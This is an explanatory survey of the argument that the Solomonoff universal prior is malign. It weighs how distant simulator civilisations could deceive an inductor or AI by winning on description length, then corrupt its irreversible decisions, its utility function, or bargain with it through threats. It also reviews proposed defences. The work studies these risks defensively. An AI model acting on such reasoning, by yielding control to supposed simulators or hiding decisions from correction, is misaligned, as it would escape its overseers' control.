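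Factions in the same universe don't need acausal trade to divide a channel. Unlike rivals in different universes, they can talk to each other, inspect each other's equipment and punish cheating, so they can divide it as they would any other property.

Christiano expects simulators to agree to use their influence to promote compromise values, but says few people share his confidence in this kind of coordination. If he is wrong, the lack of coordination hurts the simulators more than it helps the inductor. Rivals who don't reach a bargain still outweigh the intended hypothesis if they all try to manipulate the inductor, so they still corrupt its prediction.

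## What each targeting choice adds to the hypothesis's description length

Simulators can draw up a list of a billion targets without lengthening their program. The program consists of their universe's laws and starting conditions and a rule for reading the output, and the inhabitants work out the list while it runs. Similarly, a program that prints the primes in order doesn't contain a list of them. But a program that prints only the 738,201,469th prime must also contain that number, which takes about 30 bits. Printing only one particular message from the simulators' billion likewise adds about 30 bits.

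In general, targeting a particular inductor adds log₂(1/q) bits to the hypothesis's description length, where q is the share of the simulators' output that goes to that inductor. The simulators' method for choosing targets adds no bits, and neither does their plan to deceive, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls "not hardcoded".

One critic thought the simulators' program would be longer than the intended hypothesis, because specifying the inductor's string would take as many bits as the string's natural explanation, and the program would also have to specify a deceptive agent. Christiano replied that the agent adds almost no bits once the program specifies a universe suitable for life, which the intended hypothesis must also do. He added that the simulators need fewer bits to specify the string because they choose only among strings worth influencing.

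### Labels, coin flips and other simulators

Suppose the simulators divide their output equally among eight inductors. Specifying one of them then takes three bits. These can be a label in the program for the message it reads, or random input bits that determine which message the simulators write.

The hypothesis can also lose prior weight without labels or chance events. If there are eight kinds of simulator universe with equal weight, and each always targets a different inductor, then any given message gets an eighth of the total weight of the simulators' programs.

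The inductor's string gets a weight of a/8 in all three cases. The cases differ mainly in whether the three bits count as part of a program or as a probability within a hypothesis, which correspond to two standard definitions of the universal prior. Solomonoff's definition feeds random bits to a machine, while Leonid Levin's mixes all the probability distributions in a certain broad class. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes it as well known that the two agree up to a multiplicative constant. The constant can shift the odds by a fixed number of bits, which might decide a close contest, but it doesn't grow with the number of targets.

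If the simulators write eight labelled messages, the label adds three bits to the hypothesis's description length. These bits already account for the chance that the program reads a message meant for another inductor, so a separate penalty for that chance would count the same choice twice.

Cohen and Christiano described this cost differently. Cohen wrote it as the bits needed to specify a camera on Earth minus the bits that importance weighting saves. Christiano preferred the logarithm of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence. In the earlier illustration, the camera takes 111 bits and important strings make up 2^(−50) of the prior, so Cohen's subtraction gives 61 bits. If every important camera were equally hard to specify, there would be 2^61 of them, and Christiano's logarithm would also give 61 bits. Christiano objected that Cohen's version computes a rather small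 number as the difference between two giant ones. If both figures also included 16,000 bits for physics, a 1% error in either would be about 160 bits, more than twice the answer.

### What a shorter list saves

Simulators could cut the cost to nothing by targeting a single inductor. Cohen's answer was that they would then probably miss us.

Suppose there are 128 equally attractive inductors. If simulators target all of them, the hypothesis for each inductor needs seven extra bits to specify which one it is. If they target only one, its hypothesis needs no extra bits, but any particular inductor has a 99% chance of not being the target. If many civilisations in different universes each target one inductor and choose differently, about one in 128 chooses ours, which reduces the total weight of their hypotheses for us by the same factor as seven extra bits would.

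So a shorter list concentrates the danger on fewer inductors without changing the average. If a single simple universe has nearly all the weight on the inductor's machine, as Xu suspects may be common, a list of one leaves 127 inductors unaffected and gives the simulators seven more bits against the one they target. No labelling can improve on this for every inductor, because at most 2^k inductors can have a label of k bits or fewer.

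The simulators might try to shorten the list using what they know about their own world. For example, they could target only inductors whose universe resembles theirs. Cohen argued that this saves nothing, because the program then has to specify a simulator universe that resembles the inductor's. If there are 1,024 equally common kinds of universe, the condition removes ten bits from the label, but only simulators in one universe in 1,024 would now target the inductor, and specifying such a universe adds the ten bits back.

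A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested an extreme case in which the simulators live in the inductor's own future and reuse records of what somebody once fed into the prior. They would not have to simulate another universe or single out the inductor's universe from others, but only programs that compute that universe contain them.

Cohen's equality holds when simulators and inductors are distributed the same way across kinds of universe. If a kind of universe has half the simulators but only a thousandth of the inductors, simulators who target their own kind give those inductors about 500 times as much weight as they would by targeting everyone. Inductors elsewhere get correspondingly less. Xu similarly suggests that a hypothesis with bits to spare could use them to specify a universe whose inhabitants are especially likely to care about one particular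 decision. Using ten bits this way is a net gain if it raises that decision's share of the output more than a thousandfold, which can happen for some decisions but not for most.

### A program that selects important strings directly

Cohen proposed a stronger competitor to the simulators than the intended hypothesis, the *directly programmed rival*. This program scans possible universes for strings that people use to make important decisions and prints each one with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior. It selects strings the same way the simulators do, but it contains no simulators with an agenda, so it continues each string correctly.

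Let d be the rival's weight. It gives the inductor's string the same share q as the simulators do, so the odds between them are

simulators : rival = aq / dq = a / d.

The bits needed to single out the inductor and describe its camera cancel between the competing hypotheses. In Cohen's terms, which hypothesis is shorter depends on whether the shortest description of the importance-weighted prior is a definition of importance or "that thing consequentialists sometimes output".

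Suppose *a* is 2^(−40) and important strings make up 2^(−50) of the prior. The simulators then outweigh every intended hypothesis by about a thousand to one. If the rival has a weight of 2^(−30), it outweighs the simulators by the same factor, and the inductor's predictions are almost always right even though the intended hypothesis has much less weight than either.

The rival program has to define an important use of the universal prior. Christiano pointed out that the definition would have to refer to whichever version of the prior people use in the universe that contains the string. Spelling out one version would already make the program too long, because there are so many languages to choose from.

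The choice of universal machine raises a similar difficulty. Simulators can tell from their own physics which machines favour them. A direct program that made the same selection would have to contain a description of the machine it runs on, written in that machine's own language. One participant in a separate discussion doubted that this would give the simulators an advantage, but changed his mind after working through the terms. Even if a short program could list every important use of any given prior, as he assumed, the direct program would have to give that program a description of the machine, while the simulators' program would not.

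Cohen did not think the simulators' freedom to use the right weighting over possible worlds would help them here. He argued that if a better weighting exists, it is not complicated to build the rival hypothesis on it too.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen gave a point estimate for each item on both sides, and a range with a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after an hour of thinking and writing. The ranges therefore show how much he expected to change his mind, and don't directly measure how far he might be from the truth.

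| What the hypothesis must specify | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The simulators guess correctly about the output they control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to write importance-weighted strings | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the simulators** | **96, later 81** | |
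| **Directly programmed rival** | **30** | 18–100 |

He left out the bits a program needs to do anything more interesting than print nothing or endless zeros, since both sides need them.

The rival's description is 66 bits shorter than the simulators' on the original figures. On the revised figures it is 51 bits shorter, which favors the rival by about two quadrillion to one. The revised ranges add up to 44 to 187 bits for the simulators, which overlaps with the rival's 18 to 100. But Cohen described the ranges as fairly correlated. If that includes the rival's, the figures are probably all low or all high together, and the simulators' total is higher in both cases.

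Cohen reduced the third item after Christiano asked what it meant. He might have said one to five bits if the channel only had to be one that an advanced civilisation could control. Most of his estimate covered the chance that the program reads the message the way the simulators expect.

The fifth item is separate because Cohen thought most civilisations that try to influence their output would be trying to survive, believing that someone will switch them off after a wrong bit. He estimated that only one attempt in 32 would be deceptive, which adds five bits. Honest simulators would then outweigh deceptive ones by 31 to 1, so the inductor would be fairly safe even if simulators beat every other hypothesis. If nobody runs the machines, as Christiano believes, most of the five bits disappear.

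### Christiano's replies

Christiano objected that the comparison was uneven because the rival can search many universes for its target, while the simulators' program has to specify one universe, run it until life appears, and read from a fixed place. He proposed replacing the first three items with the simplest program that also searches many universes, but for a pattern that simulators could make so that the program would select it. The program might look for the most frequent sequence, the highest-energy events, or whatever is strangest by some other measure.

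Christiano thought it extremely likely that specifying the easiest pattern a civilisation could make takes fewer bits than specifying an important prediction. He found it hard to imagine any way of specifying an important prediction that lacked an obviously simpler counterpart that simulators could exploit.

He also wanted to merge the last two items into one, the wish to influence predictors, because anyone with that wish would both select important strings and deceive. Cohen's 15 and 5 bits together imply that only one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. Christiano called this surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, and said that it depends on how many resources the attempt takes. If the program searches for patterns that rarely occur unless someone makes them on purpose, it also finds civilisations that have already decided to try, which removes most of the 15 bits.

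Cohen accepted that searching would save many bits. He still thought that searching for simulators' messages and searching for important predictions would take similar numbers of bits, and his preliminary guess was that they are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A program that looks for messages has the extra work of combining them or deciding which takes precedence, since it may find many, and then turning a physical object into a string of bits. He added that a narrower category isn't always harder to specify. All prime numbers have fewer than six factors, but "prime" is probably the simpler description.

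After these changes, the simulators lead if the search for their messages, plus the improbability that they try, takes fewer bits than the search for important predictions. Suppose each search takes 30 bits. With Cohen's 20 bits for motive, the simulators are behind by about a million to one. If one civilisation in a hundred tries, motive takes about 7 bits and they are behind by about a hundred to one. If the search for their messages also takes 15 bits fewer than the search for important predictions, they lead with a total of about 22 bits against 30.

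The dispute has therefore shrunk from 51 bits to a margin that Cohen's preliminary guess could reverse. Neither Cohen nor Christiano wrote either search as a program, so the figures are judgements about how long such programs would be. Christiano expected the result to strongly favour the simulators.

### The only user and one of very many

Steiner compares the simulators with the intended hypothesis again, and his result depends on how many people use the prior. He starts from everything one person perceives in 80 years, which at ten million bits a second is a string of about 10^16 bits. Writing the Earth's state directly into a program would take about 10^51 bits, roughly one for each electron. The intended hypothesis is much shorter because it computes the whole universe, which might take only a few hundred bits, and then picks out the person.

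Steiner thinks that specifying the person takes far more bits than specifying the universe. In quantum physics, chance events lead to many branches with different histories, and the program has to specify the right one. He finds the total hard to estimate, but notes that a person could collect 10^8 random bits by listening to a Geiger counter for a few years.

The simulators have to pick out the same person from everyone in any universe who uses the prior. Steiner divides this into picking out the universe and then picking out the person among its users. If only one person in the universe ever consults the oracle that returns the prior's probabilities, the simulators need little more than the few hundred bits for the universe, and Steiner is confident that they will control the answer. If everyone comparable has used the oracle, picking out one user takes as many bits as picking out one person,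 and the simulators still have to specify the universe, so any single use is probably safe. He thinks the first person to find the oracle and use it for a crucial decision is an easy target, especially if that person has never heard of these arguments and will predictably trust the result.

His comparison amounts to a simple formula. Let *n* be the number of comparable people, *u* the number who use the oracle, and *K* the number of bits needed to pick out the universe. If the other terms cancel, the simulators lead by

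log₂(n/u) − K bits.

With K at 300, the simulators lead only if fewer than one person in 2^300 uses the oracle, so the result depends heavily on how branches are counted. If nearly every branch eventually has a first user, the simulators must specify the branch, just as the intended hypothesis must. Being first then saves only about 37 bits, the number needed to pick one person out of the hundred billion or so who have lived in a branch. By this measure, the first user is an easy target only if hardly any branches contain one, or if so few universes have oracles that picking out ours takes far fewer bits than describing it in full.

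One commenter calculated the length of an address without branches. The observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes and has lasted for about 10^62 Planck times, so an event's address takes about 615 bits for the place and 206 for the time. Steiner replied that this is enough in a classical universe but not in a quantum one. Even if an address takes just the commenter's 821 bits, the only user in a universe that takes 300 bits to specify would be an easy target, with the simulators 521 bits ahead.

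### A trillion copies

Cole Wyeth discussed Christiano's argument in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (January 2025). (AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by predicting with the universal prior.) He called the inductor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Predictoria's own physics can already explain the observations made there, so he thought the idea that Adversaria is simulating it only added complexity to the hypothesis. He also complained that people were making claims about the universal prior without proving theorems.

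Wei Dai, another participant, replied by writing out the length of both explanations. He supposed that the two universes have the same deterministic laws P but different starting conditions, and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, and K(x|P) the extra length when P is already given, the totals are

real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions | P) + a pointer to the planet

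one simulation: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | P) + a pointer to the simulation.

The second line doesn't describe the simulating machinery, because Adversaria's inhabitants build it themselves. If the corresponding terms are about the same length, each simulation has about as much weight as the original, so a trillion simulations far outweigh it. Dai accepted that many civilisations would never run simulations, but thought the number of simulations would more than compensate. For instance, if one civilisation in a million runs a trillion simulations, simulations still outnumber originals by a million to one.

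Wyeth accepted the form of this comparison but denied that running a trillion simulations gives a trillion times the weight of running one. The factor depends on how a program finds a copy. If it picks a place in Adversaria at random, it is a trillion times as likely to land on a copy when there are a trillion of them. But if it searches for a simulation by some rule, it may find a single copy as easily as it would find a trillion. Specifying any one of the trillion then takes about 40 more bits, so their weights add up to the weight of the single copy.

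Dai's calculation also assumes that Adversaria simulates Predictoria rather than another world. In a separate debate about simulated AIs, one participant argued that pointing to a simulated Earth takes no more bits than pointing to the real one, since both require specifying a branch, a planet, and a time and place. His opponent agreed only for simulators who have one simulation to run. If they can choose among 2^N worlds, he argued, specifying one takes N more bits.

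That N is smallest when the simulators sample worlds as often as physics produces them. The opponent compared this with gas that started in one corner of a box and has long since filled it. Someone who works out a plausible distribution of particles from how the box looks now will include vastly more possibilities than could have come from that corner. Starting from the box as it was ten minutes earlier hardly helps. Matching physics requires starting from the corner, so simulators who want a short pointer have to simulate each universe from its beginning.

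### The moment of the false prediction

A hypothesis about simulators must also specify when the deception happens. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth's answer to Dai, treats this as a pointer to a particular moment. There are only so many short descriptions, so moments that have one become rarer over time, and an inductor that sees no departure from ordinary physics gradually learns that it isn't in that kind of simulation. But Wyeth grants that description length grows very slowly, so the possibility of a departure could influence an inductor for many years, particularly around important decisions.

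Dai had anticipated the loss of weight. Once a simulation has departed from real history, its owners can shut it down and use the computing power for a new one that starts from an untouched copy. This keeps the number of simulations that match the data the inductor has seen so far from falling.

This can't keep the danger constant forever, because the simulators' programs have a limited total weight, *a*. Each program can make only one false prediction before the data eliminate it. If the programs that deceive the inductor at a given moment must outweigh the intended hypothesis, which has weight *m*, there can be at most *a*/*m* such moments. If *a* is a thousand times *m*, the simulators can deceive one inductor at most a thousand times, however they reuse their computers. In the earlier illustration, where *a* is 2^(−40) and *m* is 2^(−111), the limit is 2^71, which is too high to protect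 anyone.

### How much of the pointer comes free

Wyeth originally rejected the argument because Adversaria's pointer has to specify the inductor's planet too, so the simulators' physics seemed to add extra bits. He changed his mind because Adversaria would only want to influence decision-makers. By considering only planets with life, it gets "most of" the pointer without using extra bits. The intended hypothesis needs bits to specify that the sensor is on a robot or in a brain, and not inside a star or a random cloud of dust.

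He was unsure whether those bits outnumber the bits for Adversaria's physics, but he argued that they can't do so by much. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program that already computes Adversaria needs few extra bits to define intelligence, and can use that definition to find the inductor's planet. This program is a directly programmed rival that uses the simulators only as examples of intelligence and ignores their messages. If extracting the definition takes 20 bits more than reading a message does, the simulators can outweigh this rival by at most 20 bits. This agrees with his conclusion that Adversaria "doesn't drastically beat out alternatives" even if it meets every requirement.

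The limit applies only to finding intelligence. A rival would need further bits to match the other things simulators select for, such as an inductor's universal machine.

Wyeth also has doubts about the inductor's side. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators must run far more simulations to include it. It also has to reason about Adversaria, which is presumably hard and can only be done approximately. He no longer considers the argument obviously flawed, but he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

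## What makes an inductor a likely or an unlikely target

The way an inductor collects data, its choice of universal machine and its use of predictions each affect *q*, *m* or *V*, though the inductor can't change the simulators' physics. Simulators who study inductors closely will notice these differences and use them to choose targets.

### Decisions that nobody can correct

An inductor eliminates programs once it finds out that their predictions were false, so simulators want to influence decisions that can't be reversed by then. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that the universal prior's long-run accuracy must remove the danger once an inductor has enough data. Christiano answered that simulators only need to recognise important decisions on which the inductor gets no feedback, and can predict honestly everywhere else. He agreed that simulators wouldn't matter much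 to someone who got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

Feedback protects an inductor better than the earlier limit of *a*/*m* false predictions suggests. That limit only requires the deceiving programs to outweigh the intended hypothesis. But any simulators' programs that are waiting for a later moment still predict correctly, so for now they add to the weight against the deceivers. Suppose an inductor acts on any prediction that it considers at least as likely as not. Each time simulators fool it and it finds out, at least half of the total weight of its remaining hypotheses disappears, and that total can't fall below *m*. Simulators can therefore fool it at most

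log₂(1 + aq/m)

times. A lead of 1,000 to 1 allows nine such deceptions, and a lead of two million to one allows 20. If the inductor acts only on predictions that it considers 99% likely, each failure removes at least 99% of the weight, and the larger lead allows only three.

So *V* depends on how an inductor divides up its decisions. An inductor that makes ten thousand equal investments, and checks each before making the next, loses at most 20 of them (0.2% of its money) to simulators with the larger lead, but one that invests everything at once can lose it all.

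The formula assumes that the inductor learns from its mistakes. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on the online encyclopaedia Arbital edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, considers an AI that concludes it is probably one of many copies in a distant superintelligence's simulations. In the comments, Christiano says that if such an AI made only a few mistakes, people could limit the damage by correcting them, provided that a few mistakes couldn't do great harm. But an AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes. He calls that a failure of learning, because after a hundred such mistakes the AI should conclude that it isn't in a simulation.

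An inductor that started with the same odds and conditioned on the universal prior could make at most 16 of these mistakes. An AI that makes thousands must be judging its situation anew each time, perhaps by counting copies of itself, including any that the simulators have just started. The reply to Christiano was that the AI's belief that it is in a simulation might be true. Simulating an early AI takes little compute, so a superintelligence that benefits from the belief could actually run millions of copies, and a procedure that corrects only false beliefs would leave this one in place.

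An inductor that compares several options gets even less feedback, because it sees only the result of the option it chooses. If simulators make option B look disastrous and the inductor chooses A, nobody tests the prediction about B and the programs that made it keep their weight, so the limit on deceptions doesn't apply. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that a program with goals of its own could lie only about options that nobody is likely to choose.

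Xu describes what may be the most attractive target, an idea credited to Christiano. A desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function, a ranking of possible outcomes, and lets it govern the entire future. This is a single decision that humanity cannot retry. Xu expects the utility function to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a fraction of human values mixed in if acausal trade works.

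Inductors who make trivial predictions have a small *V*, so simulators would normally give them almost none of their output. But Xu speculates that some civilisations might just want to predict well. These could concentrate on the universal machines that give their own universe extra weight, and might outperform other programs in the long run. Xu isn't sure whether this would be harmful, but suggests that these civilisations might want to make the inductor's universe more predictable, and warns that guesses about simulators' preferences are likely to be wrong. As long as these civilisations only predict, they help the inductor, because their weight counts against simulators who lie to it.

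### Observations that are easy to guess

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who feed an inductor a string from a sensor and ask it to predict the next bits, which a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. The inductor is supposed to give the human's answer a year early.

Taylor assumes a repaired universal prior, which treats the inductor as possibly any of the devices in the universe that have received its string. This removes the advantage simulators get from ignoring strings nobody uses. But aliens can build their own inductors and feed them the same string, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. If they do this often enough, most of the inductors that have received the string are theirs, so the humans' inductor predicts the aliens' message.

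The aliens only have to guess the string, not what the human would conclude after a year, because they replace that conclusion with their own message. The people outside also get no feedback until the year is over, and by then they may have acted on the message.

How hard the string is to guess depends on what the inductor conditions on. Raw camera footage protects an inductor better than a tidy summary in a standard format, because it contains more bits that the simulators can't work out. Very short strings also protect an inductor, because a program can contain an *n*-bit string and add an arbitrary ending, which gives it a weight of roughly 2^(−n). In the illustration where the simulators' programs for one inductor weigh 2^(−90), such programs would outweigh them on a 50-bit string by about a trillion to one. The most exposed inductor uses a string long enough to rule out these programs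 but with few details that only an exact simulation would reveal.

An inductor might try to discount simulated observers as unreal. Taylor answers that the aliens could use "zoos", real planets that resemble those where life evolves naturally. People on these planets would build the inductor themselves, and nanobots would influence what the person in the sealed room says. Most physical Earths would then feed their inductors bits that aliens had chosen. The unmodified universal prior doesn't distinguish simulated copies from physical ones, so zoos matter only for inductors that discount simulations.

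Simulators are more likely to target a civilisation that has not spread far than one that has already settled a galaxy, which takes far more resources to imitate. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, by David Matolcsi, points out that many pivotal decisions probably come before a civilisation leaves its home planet or the neighbouring stars. At that stage, simulators can use a single planet to imitate its whole world, while *V* may include the entire future of its universe.

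### An unpredictable universal machine

Simulators gain most from inductors whose universal machine gives the simulators' universe a short description. Xu proposes hiding the choice of machine from simulators by letting very precise historical data determine it. For example, someone could use the last digits of old temperature readings to pick one machine from a list of a million. Simulators who couldn't recover those digits wouldn't know whether the inductor's machine favoured them, and Xu hopes that every civilisation would then lose interest in the inductor's decision.

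Suppose the simulators' programs have a large weight on only one of the million machines. The inductor then has a one in a million chance of being worth targeting. Under Christiano's rule, the simulators give its string about a millionth of the output they would give it if they knew that it used the favourable machine. They therefore lose 20 bits even if the inductor does use that machine, and *a* is small if it uses any other.

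Xu says the proposal assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. Simulators usually need an exact history to get the observation string, and if the temperature readings belong to the same history, the simulators will probably have those too. So the proposal adds the most protection for inductors whose strings are easy to guess, like the one in Taylor's example.

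It also assumes that civilisations in different universes can't coordinate. If each machine on the list favours a different civilisation, and these civilisations all agree through acausal trade to write the same continuation, then that continuation gets a large weight whichever machine is picked.

The inductor has to choose its list carefully, because a strange machine can also reduce *m*. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) points out that on some universal machine, a very short program describes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. A sensible list would leave out such machines. But the more alike the remaining machines are, the more likely a universe with a short description on one of them is to have a short description on all of them.

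Xu also considers what happens if people everywhere reason alike. If every civilisation distrusts the universal prior and refuses to use it for decisions, simulators have nobody to target. That leaves only civilisations that haven't noticed the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. Xu's example is a universe with so much computing power that its inhabitants can start using a close approximation to the prior as soon as somebody discovers it. Like the first user of Steiner's oracle, they would have little time to become suspicious.

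### A long record without interference

Wyeth argues that pivotal moments become rarer over time, which would make an inductor a less likely target once it has received honest data for a long time. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he suggests defining pivotal moments as those with short descriptions. Fewer than 2^21 moments can have a description of 20 bits or less, so fewer than one in 400 of the first billion moments do.

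The weight an inductor gives to simulators' programs falls slowly as moments pass without interference. Suppose simulators interfere only at moments whose numbers are powers of two, and a share 1/(n(n+1)) of their programs interferes at moment 2^n. These shares add up to 1. After a million moments without interference, about 1/21 of the programs remain, and after a trillion, about 1/41. A record a million times longer only halves the share that remains. If the odds began at two million to one in the simulators' favor, they would still be about 50,000 to 1 after a trillion moments.

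Simulators would choose when to interfere by a moment's importance as well as its simplicity, and Wyeth uses the word "pivotal" only for moments they care about. A year without interference is therefore weak evidence that an inductor is safe from simulators who are waiting for a crisis. Its record is reassuring only if simulators left alone earlier decisions that were about as attractive to them as the next one. An inductor approaching the largest decision it will ever make has no such evidence.

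One commenter imagined civilisations that promise to reward their simulated copies of an inductor for obeying them. Wyeth replied that the inductor starts to learn as soon as a promised reward fails to appear. He added that threats might remain credible for longer, because an inductor that always obeys never finds out whether it would have been punished. The commenter answered that the inductor can also discover a broken promise too late, if it first has to do something irreversible, such as handing over all its power.

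### Weighing outcomes by their stakes

In Matolcsi's story about the oracle and the aliens, the humans ask how likely their president is to approve of the outcome of a decision ten years later. Matolcsi thinks their biggest mistake was to ask for a probability. The oracle believes it is probably in a simulation that takes few resources to run, so it predicts what the simulators would show it. But the decision affects large parts of the universe in the real world, and only the resources the simulators have set aside in the simulation. Someone who cares about consequences in proportion to their size should multiply the probability of being in each world by what is at stake there.

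Let *S* be the value that depends on the decision in the real world, and *s* the value that depends on it in the simulation. The odds that matter for the decision are then

(aq/m) × (s/S).

If the odds are two million to one that an agent is in a simulation, but a simulated decision controls only a trillionth as much as a real one, then the odds weighted by how much the decision controls are 500,000 to one against the simulation. The agent may therefore be almost certain that it is in a simulation and still act as if it weren't. Matolcsi says he bets roughly this way.

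This reduces *V* for agents who make decisions, but an inductor that only reports probabilities remains as vulnerable as before if its users take the reports at face value. One of Matolcsi's commenters suggested designing an oracle to give its makers accurate answers in the real world and to be indifferent to how well it predicts in simulations.

Simulators can still influence an agent who weighs the stakes, but they have to raise *s* by offering it something of real value. With a lead of two million to one, they need to offer only slightly more than a two-millionth of what they want. Matolcsi considers such an offer a fair deal, not manipulation, and would like humanity to make deals like this if it gets a reasonable share.

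The deal is fair only if the odds are right. A commenter on Wyeth's post feared that simulators with a better prior would exploit an inductor that gives too much weight to universes a few bits simpler than its own. The inductor would trade its whole universe for a small share of theirs, and if its machine overstates their weight by 20 bits, that share is about a millionth of what it should be. Wyeth thought experience should correct a mistaken prior, but the commenter replied that no observation can do so while the simulation looks exactly like the real world.

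Taylor considers having an inductor give more weight to copies whose decisions matter more, since a natural Earth has more influence over the universe than a zoo Earth. But the inductor's designers would have to say in advance which parts of the universe are important. If their measure overvalues some region, the aliens can give zoo Earths control of that region and lose nothing they care about. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right before one can do induction, and reports that Christiano was too.

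A commenter replied that nobody needs to define importance by hand, because an agent with the correct utility function would take it into account. The commenter conceded that this only moves the problem. If the agent learns its utility function by observing a human teacher, simulators that can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt the utility function.

### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

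The same commenter suggested that an agent learning from a teacher should heavily discount the times when its hypotheses disagree. Simulators can't make the hypotheses disagree all the time, because each false prediction the agent checks reduces the weight of the hypothesis that made it. An inductor could follow a similar rule and refuse to act whenever even a small part of its weight supports a different prediction. Simulators could then stop it from acting but couldn't choose its action.

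The rule works only if the intended hypothesis has enough weight to trigger it. In the illustration with a lead of two million to one, the intended hypothesis has about a two-millionth of the total weight, so its disagreement would stop an inductor that stops when a billionth of its weight disagrees. Christiano points out that such a threshold fails once the simulators' hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the intended hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them.

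Taylor's commenter proposed increasing *m* by letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with only a small increase in length. A program could then find the agent's sensor by searching the universe for that code. Simulators can also run the code in their own universe, so their programs may get a similar shortcut, but the simulators lose much of the advantage of choosing a convenient output channel.

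In Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the world without a separate rule for reading off the observer's data. She argues that simulators would then lose their astronomical advantage, and that confidence thresholds could deal with whatever advantage remained. Christiano agreed that the theory removes one of their advantages but doubted that this was enough, since they would still gain by concentrating on important decisions.

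Kosoy also points out that if the threshold is so strict that every tiny conflict makes the inductor stop, it never acts. With a threshold of one in a billion, simulators who are 29 bits behind can't control a prediction but can still block it. Simulators who benefit from delay would therefore prefer a very cautious inductor to a less cautious one, which would ignore them.

### Ignoring simulators

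An inductor that works out what the prior implies by reasoning can be influenced only through its own model of the simulators. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* therefore proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens. The AI would then have to avoid a topic that comes up naturally, for example when it asks why we see no signs of other civilisations. Christiano thought it futile to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. Not thinking about the simulators also doesn't protect an inductor that consults an oracle or runs the programs, because their output is part of the sum either way.

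An inductor can also try to avoid being targeted by knowing about the simulators and refusing to cooperate. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* argued that simulators will try to manipulate his prior only if he would act as though they had succeeded. If he firmly refuses, *V* is zero and they have no reason to try.

The reply was that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any policy, and that it gets this model from its prior. Even the belief that simulators have corrupted its prior would have to come from that prior. Simulators' hypotheses don't look suspicious to the agent, which simply believes, for instance, that most of its available actions lead to disaster.

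The first participant then tried to state the policy more formally. Simulators reproduce an agent's observations only if they expect to influence the agent, so the probability that it is in their simulation depends on how it would respond. This probability is highest if the agent takes the simulation into account and zero if it doesn't. The other participant couldn't see what it would mean for an agent to leave out part of the world model it relies on, and neither of them found a definition.

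The probability would be exactly zero only if all simulators could foresee the refusal. Those who couldn't distinguish a stubborn inductor from a compliant one with the same observation string would write the string anyway, so the stubborn inductor would face the same odds as before. It would also have to recognise which predictions to refuse, which is difficult because the simulators' hypothesis and the intended one agree until the crucial moment. The inductor could avoid this difficulty by never letting a prediction settle an irreversible decision, since it can follow that rule without knowing which hypothesis is true. However, it then couldn't rely on the prior for its most important decisions.
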